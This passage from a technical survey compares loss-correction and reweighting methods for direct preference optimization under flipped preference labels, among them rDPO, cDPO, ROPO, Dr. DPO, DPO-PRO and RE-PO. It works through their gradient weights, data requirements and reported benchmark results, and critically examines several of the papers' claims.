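$$L_{\text{cDPO}}(u) = L(u) + \varepsilon u, \qquad L_{\text{rDPO}}(u) = L(u) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,u.$$

cDPO is DPO with a charge on the margin, and rDPO is DPO with a bonus for it. The gradient weights differ by the same constants. DPO's weight on a pair is $\sigma(-u)$, cDPO's is $\sigma(-u) - \varepsilon$, and rDPO's is $\sigma(-u) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$:

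| Margin for the recorded choice | cDPO | DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 2 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

cDPO stops widening the margin at $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 1.39 here, and pushes it back beyond that. Like IPO, it gives every pair a finite target.

rDPO puts more weight on a flipped label than DPO does, and Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that its updates on flipped pairs are more aggressive in the wrong direction. The correction still works because it also raises the weight of the correct pairs, which are the majority. At a margin of 2 in favour of the better answers, the correct 80% of pairs have a total weight of $0.8 \times 0.45 = 0.36$ and the flipped 20% have $0.2 \times 1.21 = 0.24$. The difference, 0.12, is exactly the weight that clean data would have. Under plain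 DPO, the flipped pairs outweigh the correct ones at this margin.

At a 40% flip rate, the constant in rDPO's weight is 2, so the logistic part, which is always between 0 and 1, matters much less. Every pair then gets nearly the same weight, as pairs with margins below the threshold do under SLiC's hinge loss.

### A loss with no minimum

rDPO's weight never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or one third at 20% flips. On a single pair, its loss therefore keeps falling without limit as the margin grows. DPO has no finite best margin on a single pair either, but its loss can't go below zero and its push soon fades. At a margin of 5, DPO's weight is 0.007 and rDPO's is 0.34, about fifty times as large.

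When a group of pairs is so similar that the model gives them all the same margin, their average rDPO loss has a minimum at a finite margin only if more than a share $\varepsilon$ of their labels oppose the majority. Suppose one type of answer is always better, each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, and the group has ten pairs. About two times in three, two or fewer labels will oppose the majority, and the best margin will be infinite. If the model can memorize pairs one by one, every pair is its own group, and rDPO pushes each recorded label, flipped or not, towards certainty. cDPO is then the safer loss, since at a 20% flip rate it leaves a memorized wrong label with a margin of 1.39.

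The theory behind rDPO rules this out by assuming a limit on how large the model's parameters can grow. In practice, developers have to rely on short training runs.

The problem comes from combining the correction with the logistic loss. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the same construction works for IPO and SLiC, for other preference models and for full rankings. Applied to IPO, it gives, apart from a constant,

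$$\Big(u - \frac{1}{2(1-2\varepsilon)}\Big)^2.$$

Correcting the IPO loss for 20% flips raises the target margin from 0.5 to 0.83, which is still finite. Since $u$ is proportional to $\beta$, the corrected loss is ordinary IPO with $\beta$ multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. Anyone who tunes $\beta$ in IPO is therefore already trying different flip-rate corrections.

### The price in data

Removing the bias makes the loss noisier. For a given margin, the rDPO loss takes one of two values, depending on whether a flip occurred, and these are $u/(1-2\varepsilon)$ apart. Its variance is

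$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,u^2,$$

compared with $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)u^2$ for plain DPO on the same labels. Chowdhury and colleagues state the variance after multiplying the loss by $1-2\varepsilon$, which makes it equal to DPO's and keeps it bounded. That scaling doesn't move the minimum, but it weakens the useful part of the signal by the same factor, so the ratio of signal to noise is no better.

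Their main theorem turns this into an error bound. In its simplest form it covers a log-linear model, one with fixed features in which training changes only the last layer's $d$ weights. With $n$ pairs, the distance between the learned weights and the ideal ones is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest slope that the logistic function can have over the margins the model can produce. The proof compares two quantities. At the ideal weights the noisy gradient averages to zero, and its random part shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. Flips flatten the curve of the (rescaled) loss around its minimum by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, and on a flatter curve the same random push moves the minimum further. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives a bound for ordinary DPO on clean labels, which Chowdhury and colleagues describe as the first of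 its kind.

A second theorem translates the error in the weights into lost reward. It multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is large if the starting model's answers barely cover some of the features on which the answers of other possible models vary. To keep the loss of reward below $\Delta$, rDPO needs about

$$n \ge \frac{\kappa\, d}{\Delta^2\gamma^2\beta^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

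pairs. Compared with clean data, flips raise this number by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. That is 1.6 times at 10% flips, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. By this reckoning, 10,000 pairs with 40% flips are worth 400 clean ones.

Im and Li find the same factor in the data requirement for early-stopped training without correction. So rDPO gives preferences their proper strength, but the developer still needs the extra data to get their direction right.

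The factor compares two upper bounds, so the actual effect of the wrong labels could be smaller. The guarantee is also weaker for a language model whose inner layers change during training, because the general version of the theorem has an additional term that depends on the network's curvature and doesn't shrink with more data.

### The 2024 experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses by training GPT-2 large on the film-review task described earlier, with 10,000 pairs and 40% of the labels flipped. Each method trained for 1,000 steps with 16 pairs per step and $\beta = 0.1$. The mean reward at the end was:

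| Training | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

rDPO had already reached 0.99 after 200 steps and stayed there, while DPO went from 0.93 at step 200 down to 0.72 at step 400 and back up to 0.88. rDPO also kept its lead when the researchers varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is. (They ran a similar comparison with reward models and PPO.)

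The order of rDPO, DPO and cDPO is what the theory predicts, but the setting favors rDPO. The researchers knew the flip rate because they had injected the flips. They had dropped pairs of similar quality, so one answer was clearly better in every remaining pair and strong preferences were appropriate. The run covered the data only 1.6 times, so the model had little opportunity to memorize it. They also measured only reward, at a single value of $\beta$. When the better answer should always win, 40% flips make DPO's margin level off at 0.41 and cDPO's at 0.08, so both losses keep the model close to its starting point. A lower $\beta$ would have let them move it further, but the comparison doesn't show how much of rDPO's lead that would have removed. By the theory's estimate, the noisy dataset was worth only 400 clean pairs, yet it was enough to match the clean result. Perhaps the task needs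 very little data.

For a more realistic test they used Anthropic's dialogue data with its original labels. Here nobody knows the flip rate. They trained rDPO with assumed rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, checked how often each model agreed with the labels on part of the test set, and found 10% best. They then gave cDPO the same 10%. The next table shows how much each method improved on the starting model's win rate against the dataset's chosen answers:

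| Method | GPT-2 large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| rDPO | 24.3% | 51.2% |

A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model judged the GPT-2 answers, and GPT-4 judged those of Llama-2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. The methods again ranked in the predicted order, this time without injected noise. But rDPO's advantage over DPO is modest, and rDPO was tuned over four settings on part of the test set, while cDPO had to use the value that worked best for rDPO. GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B are also small and old by 2026 standards.

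### Choosing a rate nobody knows

The correction requires $\varepsilon$, which developers of real datasets don't know and may not be able to infer from the labels alone. A recorded preference of 74% could be a true preference of 90% with 20% flips, 80% with 10% flips, or 74% with none. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, comparisons among three or more answers could separate these cases, because with flips the margins inferred from the labels don't add up. In real data, however, margins may fail to add up for other reasons. A sounder method is to give labellers some pairs with unmistakable answers and count the errors. This measures their carelessness on easy pairs but is weak evidence of their error rate on hard ones.

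Agreement between labellers is also a poor guide to the flip rate. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed 27% of the time. If every pair had an obvious answer and all disagreement came from independent random flips, a flip rate of 16% would produce that much disagreement. If the labellers were instead following the Bradley–Terry model on close pairs, the flip rate in the sense that rDPO needs would be zero.

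Chowdhury and colleagues recommend choosing the flip rate used in the loss by cross-validation: train with several values and keep the one that does best on held-out pairs. If the errors are random, this can identify the best model even when the held-out labels also contain flips, because flips lower every model's score without changing the ranking. The chosen value is a tuning setting and may not match the true flip rate.

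Overestimating the flip rate is more dangerous than underestimating it, so a developer in doubt should guess low. In the running example, the true preference is 0.90 and 20% of labels are flipped. If the developer assumes 10%, rDPO's optimum is 0.80, which is still better than DPO's. If the developer assumes 25%, the optimum is 0.98. From 26% upwards, the loss has no finite optimum, and training pushes the preference towards 1. On clean data, an assumed rate of 10% has the same effect on every preference of 0.90 or more.

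The flip rate in real data is also unlikely to be the same for every pair, and when it varies, no single value is right for all of them. Suppose careful labellers get 5% of the easy pairs wrong and 35% of the hard ones, for an average of 20%. Correcting every pair at 20% gives an estimated preference of 1 for easy pairs whose true preference is 0.95, and 0.55 for hard pairs whose true preference is 0.60. *When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, addresses this with a version of DPO in which the correction depends on the individual pair.

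Biased errors are worse, because rDPO strengthens whatever preference most of the labels record, even a false one. In the earlier example, a judge reverses 60% of the labels that favour a short answer, so the recorded preference for the better, shorter answer is 0.36 instead of the true 0.90. Correcting for 20% random flips lowers it to 0.27.

Training libraries have made the correction easy to apply. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for DPO in its TRL library, lists rDPO as the "robust" loss. The developer sets `label_smoothing` to the flip rate, which must be at least 0 and less than 0.5. The default is 0. The page gives 0.1 as a typical value and attributes the recommendation to the rDPO paper, where 0.1 was the best of four values on one dataset. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* also uses 0.1 in a ready-made configuration. EasyDeL, another training library, offers a "robust"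 loss too, and describes its smoothing setting as a guard against overconfidence.

That description fits cDPO better than rDPO. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* described both methods under one setting, `label_smoothing`, which produced cDPO with the default loss and rDPO with the "robust" loss. The current page doesn't mention cDPO. In *DPOLoss*, from PyTorch's torchtune library, the setting encodes "uncertainty about the labels", and the page lists no robust loss. A developer who enters 0.1 to express doubt about the labels will therefore get smaller margins from cDPO and larger ones from rDPO.

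## Giving doubtful pairs less influence

Loss correction needs a flip rate, which developers rarely know, and applies the same rate to every label, whether it was chosen carefully or guessed. A second approach needs no flip rate. During training, it limits how much each pair can change the model if the pair seems doubtful, usually because the model strongly contradicts its label.

The case for giving doubtful pairs less influence is strong. Under DPO, a flipped pair at a margin of −2 gets about seven times the weight of a correct pair at a margin of 2, and rDPO raises both weights. Yet a label that contradicts what the model has learned from thousands of similar pairs is more likely than most to be wrong. Reducing a correct pair's influence by mistake also tends to do less harm than leaving a flipped pair's influence intact, because the model can often learn the correct pair's preference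 from similar pairs but may eventually memorize the flipped pair. And since each pair gets its own weight, the approach can handle error rates that vary across the data.

Its weakness is that a model can contradict a label because the model itself is wrong.

### Losses that random flips do not bias

The sigmoid loss replaces DPO's $-\log\sigma(u)$ with $\sigma(-u)$, the probability that the model assigns to the opposite label. No pair can add more than 1 to this loss. Its slope has size $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$, which is greatest at a margin of zero and fades in both directions. The losses on a label and its reverse always add up to 1, so averaging over random flips gives

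$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-u) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(u) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-u).$$

Flipped labels add a constant to the loss and shrink the rest of it by a common factor. With unlimited data, the model that minimizes the loss on clean labels therefore also minimizes the loss on noisy labels at any flip rate below one half, even if the rate is unknown.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, extend this to every loss for which $\ell(u)+\ell(-u)$ is constant, and call their training method SymPO. They prove that, of any two reward functions, the one with the lower loss on noisy labels also has the lower loss on clean labels. DPO has no such guarantee when a model can't fit every pair separately, as when the margins in a chain of comparisons don't add up.

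The drawback is that the loss ignores the strength of a preference. Liang and colleagues proved that its optimal model assigns a probability of 1 to whichever answer people prefer more than half the time. An answer that 60% of people prefer ends up with the same infinite margin as one that everybody prefers. Nishimori and colleagues argue that the right order is enough, because a model whose implicit rewards rank all answers correctly earns more true reward on average than the reference model. This doesn't guarantee that the improvement is large.

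They also allow for two flip rates, one for labels that favour the first answer and one for labels that favour the second. They conclude that the two rates average into one, because swapping the answers swaps the label. This holds for a judge who favours whichever answer comes first, if the order is random, but it fails if position is tied to content. Suppose the shorter answer always comes first, people prefer it with probability 0.7, and a judge reverses 40% of the labels that favour it. The shorter answer is then recorded as preferred with probability $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, so a symmetric loss learns the wrong order, as DPO does. The theory requires both rates to be below one half, so it doesn't cover their own motivating example, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's.

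### Bounding the pull and filtering the rest

ROPO, short for robust preference optimization, combines the sigmoid loss with DPO. Liang and colleagues began with the weight that they wanted a pair to have:

$$w_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-u)\,\big(1+\alpha\,\sigma(u)\big), \qquad \alpha \ge 1.$$

The loss that produces this weight is

$$L_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\big[-\log\sigma(u) + \alpha\,\sigma(-u)\big].$$

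At their setting of $\alpha = 14$, the weight peaks at 1 near a margin of zero and falls towards 0.25 as the margin becomes more negative. The flipped pair at −2 has a weight of 0.59 and the correct pair at 2 has 0.40, so the flipped pair's weight is about 1.5 times the correct pair's, down from seven times. Liang and colleagues keep the DPO term partly because it produces softer preferences, which they think could protect minority views.

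ROPO also gives each pair a second weight between 0 and 1. It fixes the sum of these weights and optimizes them together with the model to minimize the weighted loss. In the solution, the pairs with the lowest losses get a weight of 1 and the others get 0. In practice, training alternates between fitting the model and dropping the 20% of pairs with the highest loss.

To avoid losing the dropped prompts, ROPO has the model write new answers to them. It pairs each new answer with both of the original ones, always marks the original as better, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the data. That label is a guess, and it becomes less reliable as the model improves.

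Liang and colleagues tested the parts separately by training Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset covering many kinds of instruction. They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels, and GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rates were:

| Training | 0% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
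| ROPO loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| ROPO loss and filter | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Full ROPO, with new pairs | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

The table doesn't support the paper's claim that filtering is the most effective part. With 40% of the labels flipped, the loss raises DPO's result by 3.7 points, and the filter adds another 1.7. Without injected flips, the loss alone lowers DPO's result by 1.4 points.

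The differences were much larger on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. With 40% of the labels flipped, Mistral-7B's summaries beat the dataset's chosen summaries 75.8% of the time after ROPO and 49.6% after DPO. But ROPO already led by 79.0% to 63.0% with no labels flipped. Liang and colleagues attribute this lead to errors in the original data, though the newly written pairs may also explain part of it.

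They also checked which pairs a filter would catch. When Llama-2-7B was trained on TL;DR with ROPO, noisy pairs made up 60% of the highest-loss fifth of the data, compared with about 34% when it was trained with DPO. Both losses fall steadily as $u$ rises, so for any given model they rank the pairs identically. The difference must therefore come from the model that each loss produces, presumably because the ROPO model had memorized fewer flipped labels.

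### Reweighting the dataset

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, arrived at a closely related loss by a different route. Distributionally robust optimization trains a model for a range of possible datasets near the real one. Their version, Dr. DPO, considers every way of reweighting the pairs within a set distance of equal weights. The resulting loss is

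$$L_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log \operatorname{mean}\big[\sigma(u)^{1/\beta'}\big].$$

Dr. DPO multiplies each pair's weight in the DPO gradient by $\sigma(u)^{1/\beta'}$ and divides by the mean of that factor over the pairs, in practice those in the current batch. The new setting $\beta'$ controls how unequal the weights can become, and a very large value restores ordinary DPO.

With the default $\beta' = 1$, the extra factor is $\sigma(u)$, which changes DPO's pull from $\sigma(-u)$ to $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$. This product is 0.105 for both the flipped pair at $u = -2$ ($0.12 \times 0.88$) and the correct pair at $u = 2$ ($0.88 \times 0.12$), and dividing by the mean rescales both equally. Because the two pairs now pull equally hard, the update follows the majority of labels, which are correct, at every margin, and the margin no longer has the ceiling of 1.39 that 20% flips impose on DPO.

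The product $\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$ is also the slope of the sigmoid loss, which is no coincidence. At $\beta' = 1$, the Dr. DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the average $\sigma(u)$, so over a full dataset it has the same minimum as the average of $\sigma(-u)$. Dr. DPO therefore has the same tolerance of random flips as a symmetric loss, and the same tendency to turn slight preferences into certainties. For $\beta'$ above 1, the best margin is finite:

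$$u^* = \frac{\beta'}{\beta'-1}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With $\beta' = 2$, every margin is twice DPO's. If the true preference is 0.90 and flipping 20% of the labels lowers the observed preference to 0.74, the margin is 2.09, close to the correct 2.20. On clean data the margin would be 4.39, so a setting that corrects for noise in one dataset can distort the margins in another.

Distributionally robust optimization usually prepares for the worst case by giving more weight to examples that the model handles badly. Wu and colleagues describe their reweighting in those terms, but Dr. DPO gives more weight to the pairs that the model already fits well. In their toy example, with $\beta' = 0.1$, two pairs with log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0 get weights of about 2 and 0. This best-case weighting is desirable if the badly fitted pairs have wrong labels, because a worst-case weighting would concentrate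 on them.

Their main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and HH-RLHF. Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model's implicit reward agrees with the label. For the win rate, GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the dataset's chosen ones.

| Method | Accuracy, 0% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips | Win rate, 0% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
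| rDPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO leads throughout, but its accuracy advantage over DPO grows only from 2.6 points without injected flips to 3.6 points when 40% of labels are flipped. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on the injected noise. Dr. DPO's win rate is higher with 40% flips than with none, although its accuracy falls by more than seven points. Flipping labels at random shouldn't improve a model's answers, so the win rates probably contain considerable error.

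### Uncertainty about the preference only

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that methods like Dr. DPO allow the whole mix of prompts and answers to change. Developers know where their prompts come from and which model wrote the answers, but the preference remains uncertain even with more data. The paper's method, DPO-PRO, therefore varies only the preference.

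DPO-PRO starts from a soft label for each pair, an estimate $q$ of the probability that the first answer is better. A developer can average several people's votes, question an AI judge repeatedly, or convert reward-model scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO-PRO then assumes that the true probability $p$ differs from $q$ in whichever direction raises the loss, within the limit

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho.$$

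If $u$ is the margin of the first answer, the loss on a pair is $-p\log\sigma(u) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-u)$. This is a straight line in $p$, so the worst case lies at one end of the permitted range:

$$\hat p = \begin{cases} q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)} & \text{if the model favours the first answer,}\\ q + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)} & \text{if it favours the second,}\end{cases}$$

with a cut-off at 0 and 1. The formula adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

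Suppose $\rho = 0.1$ and $q = 0.6$. If the model favours the first answer at all, $\hat p$ becomes 0.445, and if it favours the second, $\hat p$ becomes 0.755. Either value pushes the margin back to zero, so the model learns no preference from the pair. The same is true of every pair with $q$ between 0.35 and 0.65. The model still learns clearer preferences, but less strongly. At $q = 0.9$, the best margin falls from 2.20 to 1.42.

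DPO-PRO therefore moves margins in the opposite direction from rDPO and Dr. DPO. If flipping 20% of labels has lowered a preference from 0.90 to 0.74, DPO-PRO with $\rho = 0.1$ lowers it further, to 0.60, which is below cDPO's 0.64. When the data contain only yes-or-no labels, $q$ is 0 or 1 and the permitted range has no width, so the method is identical to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first, which makes every pair equally doubtful.

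They trained a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-mini, on UltraFeedback. A reward model supplied the soft labels, and they mixed each one with its reverse to imitate flips at rates of 30% and 60%. Either the reward model or GPT-4o mini then compared the trained model's answers with the dataset's chosen answers:

| Method | Reward model, 0% flips | 30% | 60% | AI judge, 0% flips | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
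| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO outperforms both alternatives at every noise level when the reward model does the scoring. However, with 30% of labels flipped, it trails both at every value of $\rho$ they tried. When the AI judge does the scoring, it also trails both with no labels flipped. It leads consistently only at 60%, where most labels are wrong. Learning less from the data is an advantage there, but reversing every label would help more.

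A second test, on a public health task, fits the method's purpose better. A language model has to turn an instruction into a reward function that determines which mothers receive a limited number of calls from health workers. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) explains that an instruction such as "prioritize older individuals" is ambiguous, and that a judge can assess a reward function only through the policy it leads to. With 30% of preference labels flipped, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons and DPO 45.0%. Without flips, DPO won 55.0% and DPO-PRO only 35.3%. There is no obvious reason why flipping labels would nearly double DPO-PRO's win rate, so these figures are weak evidence for or against the method.

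### Estimating the reliability of each label

A label from a careful person deserves more influence than one from a careless person. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, build this into the loss. They assume that labeller $k$ records the correct label with probability $\eta_k$ and estimate that number during training. The model's probability for a recorded label is then

$$\eta_k\,\sigma(u) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-u).$$

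This is the quantity $m(u)$ from the discussion of cDPO, with $\eta_k$ in place of $1-\varepsilon$. RE-PO thus minimizes $-\log m(u)$, the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues left out of their experiments. It estimates the flip rate instead of requiring it as an input.

The procedure is expectation–maximization, an old statistical technique that alternates between two steps. The first step computes the probability that each label is correct, given the current model and reliabilities:

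$$w = \frac{\eta_k\,\sigma(u)}{\eta_k\,\sigma(u) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-u)} = \sigma\Big(u + \log\frac{\eta_k}{1-\eta_k}\Big).$$

The second step trains the model with $w$ as a soft label, using the loss $-w\log\sigma(u) - (1-w)\log\sigma(-u)$. It also moves $\eta_k$ towards the average $w$ of that labeller's pairs in the current batch.

The pull on the margin is $w - \sigma(u)$. With a reliability of 0.9, this is 0.10 at a margin of 2 and 0.43 at −2, so a moderately contradicted pair still pulls about four times as hard as a correct one. At −5, the pull drops to 0.05. As long as the reliability is above one half, $w$ is larger than $\sigma(u)$, so the pair keeps pulling towards its recorded label, if only weakly. This contradicts the claim by Cao and colleagues that the loss on a noisy label eventually reverses the direction of training, towards the true preference.

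The estimated reliabilities provably converge to the true ones if the model's preferences already match the true preferences. That condition assumes most of what training is meant to achieve. Without it, the labels alone may not be enough to determine the reliabilities, for the same reason that they may not be enough to determine rDPO's flip rate. In that case, the estimates also depend on the initial value of $\eta$ and on how the model generalizes across similar pairs. One test used a half-billion-parameter model and copies of UltraFeedback with different shares of injected flips. The estimates closely followed the true reliabilities, with GPT-4o's judgments taken as the truth.

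The main experiments used data without deliberately flipped labels. Cao and colleagues trained two models on pairs generated from UltraFeedback prompts and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. rDPO reached 28.1% and 37.3%, respectively. These data don't identify labellers, so RE-PO estimated a single reliability for all the pairs. On MultiPref, which has 227 identified human annotators, RE-PO's gains over DPO were 3.0 and 4.4 points.

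The seven-point gain on Mistral-7B depends heavily on the settings. It required an initial reliability of 0.9, and starting from 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave between 30.9% and 31.4%, a gain of less than three points. The speed at which $\eta$ adapts mattered about as much.

### Wrong labels and difficult pairs

The model's margin on a pair alone can't show whether the label is wrong or the pair is difficult. Since every DPO margin starts at zero, a pair gets a negative margin only when other pairs push the model the other way. The correct labels most at risk of losing influence are therefore exceptions to a general pattern. Suppose most pairs favour the more concise summary, but in one pair the concise summary leaves out the main point of the post. A careful labeller chooses the longer summary, but the training procedure can't distinguish this label from a mistake by its margin.

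The pull on such a pair varies greatly between methods:

| Margin for the recorded choice | DPO | ROPO loss, $\alpha = 14$ | Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | RE-PO, reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The figures for Dr. DPO leave out the division by the batch mean, so only comparisons within a column are exact. An exception has the most influence under DPO when the model gets it most wrong, but under Dr. DPO it has almost no influence at that point, so the model may never learn it.

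Dr. DPO can only remedy this with a larger $\beta'$. Setting it to 2 raises the pull of both flipped and difficult pairs at −5 to 0.08. ROPO's loss always leaves a contradicted pair some influence, but its filter then removes the worst fifth of the data. In the TL;DR test, 40% of the pairs in that fifth had labels that had not been flipped. Writing new answers restores a removed prompt to the data, but not the labeller's original comparison.

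DPO-PRO uses the soft label, not the margin, to measure how doubtful a pair is. If every judge agrees that the longer summary is better, the pair keeps its full influence, however strongly the model's margin favors the shorter one. This answers the objection well, provided that the judges vote independently and that someone has paid for several votes per pair. The drawback is that pairs that divide the judges lose influence instead, and many difficult questions produce such pairs.

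RE-PO can also take each labeller's reliability into account, but only when the dataset records who labelled what. At a margin of −2, a label from someone with a reliability of 0.99 has a pull of 0.81, while one from someone with a reliability of 0.6 has a pull of 0.05. If the whole dataset shares a single reliability, the pull depends only on the margin.

### Three methods from 2026

Newer methods try to limit the damage to difficult pairs or look for a signal other than the loss. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, take the cautious course. They observed that, as DPO training goes on, a small share of the pairs in each batch supplies more and more of the gradient. After the first 30% of training, CompassDPO selects the few pairs in each batch with the most negative margins and mixes in the loss on the reversed label:

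$$(1-w)\,L(u) + w\,L(-u),$$

where $L$ is the DPO loss. The pull becomes $\sigma(-u) - w$, so a large enough $w$ turns it around. A fixed budget limits the average $w$ in a batch. From the start of training, CompassDPO also reduces the losses above a threshold part of the way towards it, which weakens the gradients of these pairs without removing them. A difficult pair can still suffer, but only a limited number can do so at once.

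Liu and colleagues trained four models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, without injected flips. For Llama-3-8B, the win rates were 84.0% for CompassDPO, 82.5% for Dr. DPO, 82.1% for rDPO, 69.2% for DPO and 59.5% for cDPO. It is striking that rDPO did almost as well as Dr. DPO, since it increases the pull of contradicted pairs and Dr. DPO reduces it. What the two have in common is that they produce larger margins than DPO, while cDPO produces smaller ones. On this dataset, a stronger push towards the labels may matter more than suppressing the wrong ones. (Liu and colleagues also report greater robustness to injected flips.)

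Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, replace the margin with a measure of stability. They object that a small margin can belong either to an informative, difficult pair or to a fragile preference caused by noise. Their method, GAPO, measures the margin $M$ as the difference in average log-probability per token, without a reference model. For each batch, it shifts the model's parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the average margin fastest, and records how much each pair's margin falls. This fall, the anchor gap $\Gamma$, replaces the margin in a logistic loss, and the weight on a pair becomes

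$$\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\,\Gamma),$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed target. A large gap means a small weight, so a difficult pair keeps its influence if its margin is stable.

To a first approximation, a pair's gap is the length of its gradient times that gradient's alignment with the average gradient of the batch. A flipped pair opposes the majority, so its alignment and gap should be low or negative and its weight high. But Cho and colleagues report that in their noisy runs, the pairs with the largest gaps contained more than their share of corrupted labels, which the approximation doesn't explain.

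GAPO was nonetheless the most accurate method with Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, both under random flips and under flips that favoured shorter answers. Once 20% of labels were flipped to favour shorter answers, Dr. DPO was less accurate than plain DPO. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and 20% random flips, the gap between the robust methods was much smaller, with GAPO scoring 27.8% on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 measure and Dr. DPO 27.4%.

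Qu and colleagues let a small network learn the weights. If the weight on a label for the first answer is $g^+$ and the weight on a label for the second is $g^-$, the best DPO margin becomes

$$u^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{g^+}{g^-}.$$

Weighting the labels for the better and worse answers in the right ratio cancels the effect of any flips, including biased ones. If flips have lowered the preference for the better answer from 0.90 to 0.74, labels for that answer need about 3.2 times the weight of labels for the worse one. Qu and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training the weights to minimize the loss on clean pairs would find this ratio.

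Developers lack clean pairs, so the practical method, PACMR-DPO, uses a substitute. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back into English, then adjusts the weights so that the model's preference between the two answers stays the same for both versions of the prompt. This could separate difficult pairs from flipped ones if a preference learned from a wrong label depends on the prompt's exact wording. Qu and colleagues report the clearest improvements over other DPO variants at medium and high rates of random flips, on TL;DR and HH-RLHF. But the proof doesn't cover the substitute. A model that has learned from a biased judge to favour long answers will favour them however the prompt is worded, so it can pass the consistency check with the wrong preference.

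## Removing or relabelling wrong pairs before training

A third approach is to fix wrong labels in the data before training. Loss correction and reweighting only try to limit the effect of a flipped pair, whereas swapping its answers turns it into a correct example. The data needs cleaning only once, because any training method can then use it. Cleaning can also draw on evidence that a training run lacks, such as other models' opinions, a web search or a second look by a person. In their simulations, Gao and colleagues found that filtering the data was the most effective remedy.

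All of this depends on being able to find the wrong pairs.

### The reward gap

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the same pairs in a different order. For every pair they took the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score and averaged it over the models:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big[r_m(x,y_w) - r_m(x,y_l)\big].$$

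If this mean gap is negative, the models on average give a higher score to the answer that the labeller rejected, even though they trained on that label. This can happen because a reward model learns patterns that many pairs share and doesn't fully fit the exceptions. Averaging across models removes some of the random variation of a single training run.

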